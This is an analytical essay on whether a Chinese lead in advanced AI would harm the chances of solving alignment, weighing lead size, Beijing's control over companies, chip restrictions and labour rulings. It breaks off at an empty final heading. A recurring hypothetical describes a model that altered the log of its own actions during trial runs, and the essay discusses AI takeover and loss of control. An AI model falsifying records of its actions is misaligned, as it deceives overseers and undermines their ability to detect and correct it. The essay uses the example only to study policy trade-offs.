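# Whether a Chinese lead in advanced AI would harm the chances of solving alignment in time

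## What the question asks

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend, including when it is more capable than they are. Nobody has yet shown a method that works for such systems, and companies in the United States and China are competing to build them. American companies are currently ahead. People who study how governments and companies should steer AI disagree about whether a Chinese lead would make solving alignment less likely. The answer matters for policies such as the American restrictions that keep the most advanced chips out of China.

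In *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 October 2025, OscarD argues that a Chinese lead in advanced AI would "significantly harm our chances of solving alignment in time", because the lead would probably be narrow and hurried and the leading project would put less effort into safety. Only a few paragraphs of the essay discuss misaligned AI. Most of it is about what life would be like if China, under the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), were dominant.

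OscarD acknowledges one way a Chinese lead could help alignment. The state would probably have brought its AI developers under central control, which could reduce racing between them and leave room for more safety work. OscarD considers this effect "relatively weak". The essay is one informed person's forecast. It does not quantify "significantly", and the gap in safety effort it describes is OscarD's impression.

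### Alignment, loss of control and "in time"

Developers train modern AI systems by rewarding some outputs and discouraging others, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line. What a system learns to pursue may therefore differ from what its developers intended, and the difference can stay hidden until the system meets a situation that training did not cover. With a weak system this is a nuisance, because people can switch it off and retrain it once they notice the problem. Loss of control means that AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer stop or correct them. Writers often call the extreme case an AI takeover.

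Suppose a company has just trained a new model that does well on the standard tests, but in three of two thousand trial runs it altered the log of its own actions. The safety team wants another month to find out whether this was a fluke and whether retraining removes the behavior or only teaches the model to hide it. Everyone else wants to release the model on Monday. If the nearest rival is six months behind, waiting a month costs some revenue and leaves the company five months ahead. If the rival is three weeks behind, it will release first, perhaps with a model that nobody tested for this behavior. Using a head start for safety work instead of faster progress is called spending a lead, and a larger lead allows more of this work before a rival catches up.

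The delay caused by safety work matters more than the money spent on it. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a November 2025 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion and that safety testing might add a thousandth to that. People working in AI labs told the blogger that the true figure was closer to 1%, most of it from complexity, personnel and delay. The estimate covers the kind of testing that lawmakers were discussing at the time. Aligning a system more capable than its makers could cost far more, but nobody knows how much.

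Alignment is solved "in time" if the leading developer has a working alignment method, and uses it, before anybody builds a system that people could not stop or correct if it were misaligned. Today a company can usually withdraw a model if its release goes badly, but that would no longer work with such a system. The deadline is when the system is built, not when it is released, because a sufficiently capable system might cause trouble inside the company before any customer used it.

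A change in which country leads AI could delay a solution to alignment, if the new leader did less safety research, or make one necessary sooner, if it built faster. But a method need not be discovered in the country that needs it. A technique published in California works just as well in Beijing, provided that a developer there reads the paper and is willing to spend the time applying it. The number of safety researchers in each country is therefore relevant to the question but cannot settle it.

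### Control is a separate matter from values

Many people who would dislike a Chinese lead are worried about who would own an AI that does exactly what its owners want. They would rather the owners were American than the party-state, meaning the Chinese Communist Party and the government bodies it directs. This is a serious concern, but it is separate from the question here because it arises only if somebody has already solved alignment.

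Let *p* be the chance that people keep control of very capable AI, and *v* the value of the future if they do. Leaving aside any value of a future without human control, the prospect under a given leader is worth roughly *p* × *v*. The dispute over alignment concerns only *p*. Someone who thinks *p* is the same under either country can still prefer an American lead because they expect a higher *v*, and someone who thinks *v* is the same can prefer it because they expect a higher *p*.

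An April 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, shows how easily people slide between asking whether a country would build an aligned AI and asking what its leaders would do with one. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and USG is the US government. The opening post assumed for the sake of argument that AGI would serve the national interest of whichever great power built it, and asked why the American version should be better. One commenter objected that before asking what national leaders would do with an aligned superintelligence, one has to ask whether that nation's labs seem likely to produce one.

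Six months later, participants in another LessWrong thread, *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, discussed what people mean when they make the claim. ("X risk" is existential risk, a threat to humanity's survival or its long-term future.) In one commenter's experience, they mostly mean that a future under Chinese control would be worth less because of the values behind it. Another had heard the same person name takeover risk as the central worry on one occasion and Chinese values on another, depending on who was present. A third attributed about two-fifths of the badness to a higher risk of misaligned takeover and three-fifths to a worse future if no such takeover happens. These are anecdotes from a small circle, and another participant's experience did not match them, but they are still a reason to be cautious with expert opinion on this subject, because little can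 be inferred about a person's estimate of *p* from their preference for an American lead.

### Two readings of "if China led"

Even with values set aside, the question can be read in two ways. The forecast reading is about how alignment is likely to go in a world where China leads in AI, given what else is probably true of that world. The swap reading is about what would change if the lead moved from the United States to China and everything else stayed as close as possible to how it was.

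An invented example shows how far apart the answers can be. Suppose races are either close or lopsided, and that with an American leader, alignment is solved in time in 30% of close races and 60% of lopsided ones. Suppose a Chinese leader would be slightly more careful, raising those figures to 35% and 65%. Finally, suppose an American lead is equally likely to be close or lopsided, while a Chinese lead is close 90% of the time because China starts from behind.

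| | Chance that the race is close | Chance of alignment in time |
|---|---|---|
| The United States leads | 50% | 45% |
| China leads, forecast reading | 90% | 38% |
| China leads, swap reading | 50% | 50% |

On the forecast reading, the chance of success is seven points lower if China leads, but on the swap reading a Chinese lead raises it by five points. Both results can be correct because China is the safer leader in this example, but Chinese leads occur mostly in dangerous races.

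OscarD's forecast depends on how a Chinese lead would come about. OscarD expects the lead to be narrow because the United States is ahead now, and the concession about central control is likewise "conditional on a Chinese lead". If China and the United States simply swapped positions, neither point would necessarily apply. China would have a lead as large as the American one, and its companies would be as numerous and independent as they are today. The countries would still differ in their laws, their governments and the safety culture of their companies, meaning the habits and incentives that determine whether an organisation looks for dangers, reports them and acts on them. The commenter with the two-fifths estimate in the LessWrong thread also found the split hard to state, because a Chinese win is associated with a close race, and a close race with more racing.

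Which reading to use depends on who is asking. An analyst who learns that a Chinese company has passed all the American ones needs the forecast. Someone who wants to know whether Chinese developers are inherently more dangerous than American ones needs the swap. A minister deciding on chip exports needs something in between, because export policy mainly affects how many months separate the two countries. A commenter in the April discussion argued that people rarely get to choose between AGI in America and AGI in China. More often, the commenter said, America gets AGI first either way, and the choice is whether China follows six to twelve months later or three to six.

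### The American lead as it stands

The fair comparison is between the hurried lead that China would probably have and the lead that American companies hold in late 2026. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has argued that the United States and its allies may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. This would require them to stop evasion of the chip controls and "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a rival's. A lead of that length would allow time for a good deal of testing, but it does not exist, so it should not be the baseline.

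That lead is a matter of months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on 3 December that the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the research group Epoch AI had found a wider gap in cybersecurity, of six to seven months.

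Raschka takes an open model's score on a common scale and finds the first day on which a public closed model had reached it. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached, which puts the lag at 93 days. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it will grow by a day each day until a better open model appears. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that Kimi was available as a paid service from 23 October, which makes the lag at launch about 52 days. Willison also cites an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Kimi scored 55 that day. This briefly put a Chinese company ahead of two of the three leading American ones on that index, since the best models from OpenAI and Google both scored 53, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58.

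Other measurements fall in the same range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average general lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, so the gap has not changed much since OscarD wrote. On cyber tasks, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for an earlier Chinese model, down from six to ten months for the previous group of open models it tested. All these figures use open models as a stand-in for China and closed models for the United States, and they cover only publicly available models. Raschka warns that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The true gap between the two countries' best systems could be larger or smaller.

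Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. The other main Chinese developers are DeepSeek, whose models share its name, Alibaba, which makes Qwen, and Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, which makes GLM. Lambert (2026) lists the same four model families in a lecture, *Open Language Models*. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American frontier developers with a changing group of dozens in China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press in *China closes AI technology gap with the U.S.* (2026) that the gap between the two countries' models is "narrow and fragile".

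The American companies are even closer to one another. Mantell and Stewart reported that in October, models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, and Google's best model had 166. Epoch AI equates eight points on that index with roughly four months, so Google was about six weeks behind. If Anthropic or OpenAI had stopped for two months that autumn to test a worrying model, the first company to overtake it would probably have been American.

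## The case that a Chinese lead would harm alignment

OscarD's case rests on three claims: that fewer people in China work on misaligned superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), that a Chinese lead would be narrow and hurried, and that central control would help only a little and would bring its own problems. A reader can accept any one of these claims without the others.

The number of people matters because the leading company needs staff who can apply published techniques. Somebody there has to understand why three altered logs in two thousand runs are a bad sign, and be senior enough to delay the release. OscarD observes that most work on misaligned AI has come from the West. In the April 2025 discussion *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a commenter asked where China's counterparts were to the Western safety institutes, the labs' published safety plans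 and the employees who had resigned in protest. Another participant replied by citing a 2024 report by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, which showed that people in China do discuss AI safety, sometimes including the risk of extinction, though much less prominently than Americans do.

If a Chinese developer led with American companies only a few weeks behind, both sides would be in a hurry. The leader would have little time to spare, and the Americans would be trying to retake the lead. OscarD calls this "terrible for doing deep alignment work".

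Central control would relieve only part of that pressure. If Beijing merged its leading developers, they would stop racing one another but would still have an American rival a month behind. OscarD does not spell out the problems that centralisation creates, but one may be that fewer outsiders can see a single state project's mistakes and object to them.

### Spending a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for a large lead in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems would take over AI research and improve one another very quickly. During it, the leading country might have to wait six months for better assurance that its systems were safe, or move a large share of its computing power from capabilities to alignment. A country well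 ahead could use part of its lead to do this. Aschenbrenner thought a two-year lead would give enough time, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

A developer nine months ahead can spend six months on safety work and still lead by three, but a developer only one month ahead would fall five months behind, and a rival that did not pause would build the first very capable system. OscarD makes the same point with a three-month pause, which seems more feasible for a country one year ahead than for one a month ahead.

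| Lead at the start | After a three-month pause | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |
| 3 months | Level | 3 months behind |
| 9 months | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 24 months | 21 months ahead | 18 months ahead |

At the gap of about three months in early December 2026, a six-month American pause would have put China in front.

The table holds only if the rival keeps to its old pace, which Aschenbrenner did not take for granted. He thought China might steal an American model that could do AI research and, if it was less cautious, might then get through the intelligence explosion faster than the United States. A country can't use its lead to take more time on alignment if a rival can erase that lead with one theft, so Aschenbrenner wanted the American labs to tighten their security before anything else.

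Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents a later version of the argument, based more on everyday incentives than on a planned pause. Anthropic expects that if Chinese labs are level or close behind, companies in both countries will release models faster and skip prudent testing, and governments will put off safety rules for fear of falling behind. Anthropic competes with those labs and would gain from the restrictions it recommends, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

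How much a longer lead helps depends on *D*, the delay needed to solve alignment. A leader can delay that long and stay ahead only if *D* is shorter than its lead. Going from a one-month lead to a nine-month lead therefore helps only if *D* is between one and nine months and the leader would use the time. Suppose there is a 30% chance that *D* falls in that range and a 50% chance that a leader who could delay without losing its lead would do so. The longer lead then raises the chance of solving alignment in time by 15 percentage points.

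Those numbers are invented, and the risk would probably fall gradually with more work instead of vanishing on a particular day. But even a hurried leader can solve alignment if it takes two weeks, and neither leader can if it takes ten years. The blogger behind Astral Codex Ten thinks the safety rules under discussion in 2025 would have an effect on the race "so small that even the sign is uncertain". If solving alignment also had so little effect on the race, a narrow lead would be a poor reason to skip it.

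### What the October 2025 estimates imply

In the LessWrong thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, the opening poster expected that some government would eventually have to shut down or take over profitable AI projects for everybody's good, and doubted that the American government would do it.

One participant replied that an American win would make a takeover less likely only under three conditions. Present methods must be able to produce a superintelligence that people can control, doing so must take a real but manageable amount of extra work, and American labs must be much more likely than Chinese ones to do that work. The participant found it reasonable to believe this about American labs, but thought it unlikely that present methods could produce a controllable superintelligence at all. Someone who agrees has little reason, as far as loss of control goes,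 to care which country builds superintelligence first.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks that a developer would have a reasonable chance of avoiding a takeover if it used about 5% more resources than short-sighted commercial interest would dictate. Greenblatt added that the risk of a misaligned takeover might still be about 50%. Another participant asked how many more resources it would take to bring the risk down to 25%, 10% or 1%. The value of a long lead depends heavily on the answer, because extra months help only if they keep reducing the risk.

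On Greenblatt's estimate, the first large reduction in risk depends more on whether the leading lab is willing to make a fairly small effort than on the length of its lead. Even if the whole 5% took the form of delay, it would come to about 18 days a year, and a developer one month ahead could delay that long and still be ahead. The dispute is then about whether Chinese labs are less likely to make that effort.

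The participant who put added takeover risk at two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese win was describing a share and not an amount. With *p* again as the chance of keeping control and *v* as the value of the future if people do, the total loss is:

(*p* under the US − *p* under China) × *v* under the US + *p* under China × (*v* under the US − *v* under China)

The part before the plus sign is the loss from added takeover risk, and the rest is the loss from a worse future. If *p* under the United States is 50%, *v* is 1, and a Chinese win lowered *p* to 45%, the takeover part would be 0.05. For that to be two-fifths of the total loss, the other part would have to be 0.075, which means a future under Chinese control would be worth about a sixth less than an American one. If a Chinese win instead lowered *p* to 40%, the same two-fifths share would mean a future worth three-eighths less. The participant's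 estimate is consistent with either view, so we can't infer from it how much a Chinese win would raise the risk of takeover.

Another participant's support for policies that favour American AI rested somewhat more on safety than on values. This person argued that a larger American advantage would let the United States use more of its lead to work on safety without needing other countries to cooperate. The participant was unsure of this ranking and would not have been surprised to reverse it within six months.

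### Influence and openness

A separate argument is that AI safety campaigners in the United States have better access to American labs than to Chinese ones. If they persuaded the American labs to pause, the pause could last until the runner-up caught up, so each month of American lead would allow another month of pause. A participant in the October thread pointed out that the labs would also be more willing to agree if China were far behind.

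The participant applied the same reasoning to governments. If the United States had a comfortable lead, it would be more likely to propose an international ban on superintelligence, and China would be more likely to accept one, partly because a ban would spare it from losing the race. Warnings of extinction would also sound more sincere from the leading country. The participant cautioned that advocates may overestimate their influence, or may unconsciously feel that they would rather their own country end the world than another.

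The argument depends on where the advocate lives. A safety researcher whom officials in Beijing listen to could use the same reasoning to prefer a Chinese lead. Most such advocates are currently in the West, so the argument can help them decide what to do, but it does not show that Chinese leaders would be harder to convince if someone with good access tried.

A commenter in both LessWrong discussions argued that China's censorship and state control of the media would make the world less likely to learn of reckless decisions or of "warning shots", minor accidents that reveal a danger before a major one. The commenter cited the Chinese government's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. In the United States, voters, courts, the press and non-profit organisations can all put pressure on a developer or a government project. Another participant doubted that, if the party had decided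 to push AI hard, China would produce whistleblowers at its leading labs or a figure like Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has spent decades warning about extinction from AI.

Suppose the company with the altered logs releases its model anyway. In California, an alarmed engineer might go to a newspaper, and the story might reach a judge or a Senate committee. An engineer in Beijing would probably have to warn the authorities privately, as a LessWrong blogger suggested in *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* (2026). That could work if the officials were competent and wanted to know, but otherwise outsiders would have no way to step in.

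The American advantage in openness may be smaller than it looks. A participant in the April discussion objected that leading labs publish little wherever they are and called the two countries "equally opaque". The commenter who made the case for openness acknowledged that the United States had built the atomic bomb in secret through the Manhattan Project, though long ago. A tight race could bring such secrecy back. This argument for an American lead is therefore strongest while American developers remain private companies that outsiders can sue and report on.

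### Would an American leader spend its lead?

OscarD thinks a large American lead is more likely than a large Chinese one, but leaves open whether the United States would use its lead to slow down. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) question Aschenbrenner's assumption that Washington would regard international safety rules as an important goal. They note that the Trump administration has declared it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would be aligned.

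The United States has previously had a lead large enough to give up some of it for safety. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the lead at two or three months in 2026, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14 months. Yet the American labs ignored a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can reply that the models of 2023 were too weak to take over anything, and that a pause is worth more once there are dangerous systems to study. This is fair, but it also makes the labs' behaviour in 2023 weak evidence either way. The temptation to keep developing AI instead of pausing would be much greater during an intelligence explosion. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of a few months might then decide which country dominated the other militarily, so each month spent on safety would seem a serious military risk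 just when safety work was most needed.

A country can also be ahead without feeling secure. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies promoted the idea of a race with China in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen called Chinese dominance "the single greatest risk of AI". American companies were ahead throughout this campaign. If politicians keep hearing that China is about to win, a longer lead may not make them more patient.

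Even a patient US government would have to deal with several competing companies. If one paused alone, another American company would soon overtake it, and the country would not have used its lead to slow down. Supporters of this argument hope that a government that felt safe from China would make all the companies slow down together. That would probably take a law or an enforceable agreement, which a lead over China would not create by itself.

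A pause also leaves open what happens when it ends. In *Winning Arms Races*, Gwern Branwen asks what a country would do after reaching AGI a year or two before its rivals. The rivals would know that AGI was possible, would keep learning how to build it, and would have every reason to hurry. The leader's own system might be safe, but a follower could still build a dangerous one a year later. In *Contain and verify*, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team similarly argues that the endgame remains complicated even if the United States reaches AGI first and does so safely.

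Aschenbrenner's answer was that once an American victory was certain, the United States would offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs, in exchange for China accepting safety rules. Rendall and colleagues doubt that it would go so smoothly. China might attack before the United States reached superintelligence, and forcing it to accept the American terms afterwards could be difficult or very damaging. Less ambitiously, the United States could publish whatever alignment method it found during the pause, and followers could then use it if they were willing to spend the time.

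### China itself, or close races?

The argument that a leader can spend its lead on safety applies to any country. If Chinese companies were nine months ahead, they would be the ones who could give six months to safety. So on the swap reading, the argument gives no reason to prefer either country.

The shortage of safety researchers is more specific to China, but it may not be permanent. OscarD accepts that part of the difference exists because the West leads in AI research generally. If China overtook the United States, it would have more AI researchers and more powerful models to worry about, so it might well have more safety researchers too. A few worried people can also matter a great deal if they are in influential positions. Commenting on OscarD's essay, Joseph Chu cited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who had met a member of China's Politburo and found this person very serious about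 the danger of AI takeover.

The best reply to this is that it takes years to train safety researchers and give them authority inside a company, while a lead can change hands in months. If a Chinese developer overtook the Americans through one very good model, its safety team would still be the one it had built as a follower. The shortage is therefore a serious worry if China takes the lead suddenly, but less of one if it builds that lead over a decade.

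The difference in openness between China and the United States is the strongest reason to think that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an equally large American one. Of the differences between the two countries, it would change least if the lead changed hands, because censorship and party control over the courts do not depend on which country has the better model. How much it matters depends on whether outside pressure makes American labs safer, and on how well warnings travel inside the party-state.

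### What supporters of the argument recommend

Most of the advice is about keeping the United States ahead. OscarD endorses two goals that people in AI governance were already pursuing, which are to deny China computing power and to get the American government to take AI more seriously. Anthropic wants stronger enforcement against chip smuggling, an end to Chinese companies' use of restricted chips in data centres abroad, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. It also wants the government to deter distillation attacks.

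Asia Society objects that the gap between the two countries' models shrank while the United States was tightening its chip controls. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese labs getting around the controls and distilling American models. The narrowing doesn't show whether the controls slowed China, because nobody knows how large the gap would have been without them. Even if they did, they help alignment only if the months gained go into safety work. If American companies use those months to build faster, the controls may keep China behind without giving anyone more time to solve the problem.

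Supporters of an American lead also favour safety research in China, which would be useful whichever country ended up ahead. OscarD would welcome more people working on it there, since China might take the lead anyway. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts and thinks they will be most productive if the United States has a large advantage. Rendall and colleagues reject racing but also want the two countries to work together on safety, so that whoever builds superintelligence first is more likely to know how to align it. Funding this research from abroad is risky, however. If an American foundation suddenly sent millions of dollars to safety groups at Chinese universities, the Chinese government might see a foreign influence operation and crack down on the whole field.

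## The case that Chinese state control could help alignment

Some writers see the party-state's power over companies as a possible advantage for alignment, because a government that can crack down on a whole field of research can also halt a dangerous AI project. They argue that a state with enough authority over its domestic companies could remove the pressure these companies put on each other to cut safety work. A ruling party determined to keep power would also have a selfish reason to stop any system it could not control. And if the danger were close, such a state could move people and money into safety work faster than a market would.

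SoerenMind, a LessWrong user, made the points about coordination and mobilisation in a short note, *Favoring China in the AI race*. Victor Shih, a political scientist at UC San Diego, made the point about the party's motives in a May 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Xi Jinping's paranoid approach to AGI, debt crisis, & Politburo politics*. Shih was only explaining how the party thinks. Other people used his point to argue for a Chinese lead.

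### Rivals under one authority

Suppose the company with the altered logs has a domestic rival three weeks behind, and the rival's new model has the same fault. Each company would delay its release by a month if the other did, but neither will delay alone, so both release their models. If an official can order both to wait, neither falls behind the other, so they no longer have that reason to hurry.

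SoerenMind thinks China is in many ways better than Western countries at solving this kind of problem within its borders, because the state owns many companies directly or through chains of funds. AI companies fit that description poorly. Shih told Patel that DeepSeek began as a financial firm and ran mainly on private investors' money. But a government can give orders to companies it doesn't own, so ownership alone doesn't show how far Beijing directs its AI developers.

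SoerenMind was considering a "many-polar" future, in which many organisations deploy powerful AI and no single government owns the result. Coordination between companies matters a great deal in that future, and the drawbacks of Chinese leadership look smaller because power is spread out. SoerenMind only asked whether people should favour China in that case, and accepted that the drawbacks might outweigh the benefits. If one project pulled far ahead of the others, there would be fewer companies to coordinate, and much more would depend on who ran that project.

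The Chinese state also has no authority over American companies, so an American rival close behind would still put pressure on a leading Chinese company. State control would help much more if the two countries' positions were reversed, with several Chinese companies close together in the lead as American companies are now.

### Why the party might want a brake

Shih's main evidence is a speech at Davos by Ding Xuexiang, one of seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top decision-making body. Ding heads the party's science and technology commission and runs the office that handles day-to-day cybersecurity. In Shih's paraphrase, Ding said that China needs to invest in AI but cannot go all out without knowing what the brakes are. Shih told Patel that this reflects a fear that someone, possibly even inside the party, will use AI to usurp its power.

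Shih expected the party to respond by placing people in government agencies and companies that use advanced AI, ready to slow or stop it. Shih was "all but certain" that someone at DeepSeek's headquarters could already shut its AI down, because every major Chinese internet company has a team that can do this. Shih inferred this from how the party polices the internet and did not describe an actual arrangement at DeepSeek.

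Even a leader who cares only about staying in office, and not about humanity, would lose everything if an AI system took over. American politicians and executives share that interest, but the party has a long habit of treating any independent centre of power as a threat and making sacrifices to remove it. According to Shih, it will accept slower growth, and even deaths, to avoid losing control over the banks or giving scientists more independence. It might therefore also give up some technical progress to keep control of an AI system.

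### Moving people and money

SoerenMind accepts that China has less alignment research than the West but thinks China might be better at expanding this research "at crunch time", because its government is bigger and has more control over what people and companies work on.

According to Shih, Chinese state banks lend to companies in sectors that the government calls strategic, even if those companies never make a profit. Before lending, a bank can ask experts at the industry ministry whether the company has real technology. Alignment research earns little by itself, so banks that accept losses could fund a lot of it. The Chinese government might also be able to order that chips be reassigned to alignment, while Washington would need a law or a long negotiation.

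The difficulty is that this system rewards output. Shih told Patel that it aims for more of whatever the state wants, whether grain, metal or robots. A ministry can't measure progress on alignment the way it counts robots, because a method that fails may appear to work until someone tries it on a more capable model. Shih's example of badly directed investment is a development in Tianjin as big as Manhattan and full of empty office buildings. The equivalent in alignment would be thousands of papers that no developer could use. It also takes longer to train experienced researchers than to construct buildings, so a sudden campaign would redirect chips more easily than it would find people who knew how to use them.

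### One blogger's change of mind

The LessWrong blogger who suggested that an alarmed engineer in Beijing would have to warn the authorities privately had accepted the usual view that a Chinese win would be worse. Shih's interview raised doubts, and in June 2026 the blogger reconsidered the question. The blogger argued that the lower one's opinion of the party and its obsession with power, the more one can trust it to stop a rogue AI.

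The blogger, who claimed no expertise, made a series of comparisons using news reports and research papers, and asked Claude and Gemini for perspectives that might be missing. Three of the comparisons concern loss of control: which country is more willing to slow down, which is more likely to stop a rogue system before it escapes, and which develops its models more responsibly. The others concern how each country uses AI and would share its benefits, so they belong to the dispute about values.

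The blogger judged China more willing to slow down. The American labs had ignored the 2023 call for a pause, and in 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge not to train a system unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. China, although behind, was turning away American chips and publicising court rulings against companies that replaced workers with AI. The blogger was torn over which country was better placed to stop a rogue system. China seemed to have more of a framework for intervening, but an American employee could go to the public. American labs took more care over safety, but the blogger found no compelling evidence that Chinese models were less safe in practice as a result.

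The blogger became "much more ambivalent" about who should win, expecting that China would not win and that a Chinese victory would not be much worse. To the blogger, the pressure of the race seemed more dangerous. The essay is useful as a record of someone testing an inherited opinion, but its overall verdict combines control with values, so it does not estimate how a Chinese lead would affect the chances of solving alignment.

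Evidence that China would slow down needs scrutiny, because a country that is behind can promise restraint without giving anything up. In a discussion that DMMF started on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter thought China might be a better steward of global safety than the United States. Another, who had spent almost a decade in China, replied that Chinese talk of restraint was "completely costless" because the country was nowhere near deploying anything significant. Turning away useful chips is different, because it deprives Chinese companies of hardware they could use.

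### The chips Beijing turned away

Nvidia's H200 chip is better for training AI models than anything Chinese companies make, though it is not Nvidia's newest. The United States banned its export to China until 2025, when the Trump administration let Nvidia sell it to approved Chinese customers. Beijing then stopped most of those customers from buying it.

China did refuse the chips, though never completely. In July 2026 an American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By November about 600,000 of the chips were in storage in Hong Kong, according to Reuters's sources in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000, but even ten companies with that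 many would have only a sixth of the number in storage. The price of a server with eight H200s had roughly tripled in a year, to more than 6 million yuan. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the same Hopper family in the third quarter but had stopped shipping them by mid-November, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

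So the blogger was right that Beijing accepted a setback for its own AI developers. The reported reason was industrial policy. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) traced the restriction to China's drive to make its own technology. When Beijing began to relax it in July, analysts thought the aim was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck" while Chinese chipmakers caught up. Companies would have to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs.

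Officials also wanted companies to run models on Chinese chips and save the limited supply of H200s for training. A government afraid of building something it could not control would more likely do the reverse, since training is how developers get more capable models.

Whatever China's motive for refusing American chips, its labs had fewer good chips in 2026, and that probably slowed them. But the motive affects whether the restraint would last. A country that refuses chips to protect its own chipmakers is giving up some speed now to go faster later. If its leaders came to believe that very capable AI was a year away, waiting for better Chinese chips would make little sense, and they would have a strong reason to let the stockpile in. The restraint would then end just when it would help alignment most. If China already led in AI, it would probably have solved its chip problem too, so refusing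 American chips would no longer slow it down.

### The workers AI replaced

The best-known labour case comes from Hangzhou. Zhou, a quality assurance supervisor, checked the accuracy of large language models' answers to users. As Pak (2026) reported in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI*, the company handed this work to AI and offered Zhou a lower position with a 40% pay cut. When Zhou refused, the company ended the contract. In April 2026 an appeal court agreed that the dismissal was illegal. The company had not been downsizing or in difficulty, and adopting AI had not made it impossible to continue the contract.

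According to The Star's *China wants AI to flourish, but not at the expense of jobs* (2026), this was the third ruling in favour of a worker displaced by AI that the government had highlighted, and officials marked it as a model for future cases. In one of the earlier decisions, a Beijing arbitration panel sided with a map-data worker. In June a Guangzhou court published a similar ruling about a graphic designer.

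The blogger called such rulings a "functional brake" on AI companies' revenue. If an employer must keep paying the people that AI replaces, it has less reason to buy the AI, and AI companies have less money for the next model. A firm ban on such dismissals would have that effect, but the rulings are milder. In the Guangzhou case, the company had paid 41,000 yuan in severance and the court ordered another 35,000, according to Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026). The total is about three months of Zhou's old salary. An employer could pay that and still save money within the year if the AI was cheap.

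Enforcement is also weak. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told Michigan Public that the state has neither the capacity nor the interest to enforce its labour laws rigorously. In *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, Chan and Fu (2026) found that Chinese technology companies were still cutting or restructuring tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. Any restraint on AI adoption has not slowed it much. Chan and Fu cite a market research firm's finding that 47.5% of Chinese industrial companies said they used AI models and agents in 2025, up from 9.6% a year earlier.

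*The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) attributes the rulings to the party's fear of unrest. Many citizens tolerate one-party rule in exchange for rising living standards, and mass unemployment would break that bargain. Scanlon's best example is from Wuhan, where taxi drivers petitioned the city in 2024 to restrict Baidu's robotaxis. An online uproar followed, and for several months the authorities approved no new vehicles and no expansion to other cities. The government nevertheless wants 70% of key sectors to adopt AI by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

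The robotaxi freeze does support part of Shih's argument. The party will hold back a technology it likes, and a leading company that makes it, when it sees a threat to its rule. But the party can easily notice taxi drivers' anger, while an altered log would not bring people out to protest. The Hangzhou case shows how far labour policy is from alignment. Zhou's job was to catch an AI's mistakes, but the court had to decide only whether the dismissal was lawful, not whether a person should still be checking the AI.

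### A brake and an accelerator

The Chinese government could also use its power over companies to make them all speed up instead of slow down. Shih expects it to pour money into AI and help DeepSeek find chips, and thinks Xi Jinping, China's leader, personally wants to beat the United States in technology. Patel pointed out that officials first reacted to DeepSeek's success with enthusiasm. Xi met its founder and other business leaders and called for faster progress. The banks that could fund unprofitable safety research could also keep a reckless developer in business long after private investors had given up.

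Supporters of central control can reply that it at least gives the state the power to stop AI development, whereas companies in a race may be unable to slow down even if they all want to. The value of that power depends on how likely the state is to use it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that alignment is solved in time in 30% of cases if companies race freely, 60% if the state slows them down and 20% if it drives them faster. State control then improves the odds if the chance that the state slows companies down is above 25%. If a state-driven rush would cut success to 10%, that chance would have to be above 40%. Someone can therefore doubt that Beijing would usually be careful and still think its control would help. A close American rival would make caution less likely.

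### Controlling speech or controlling models

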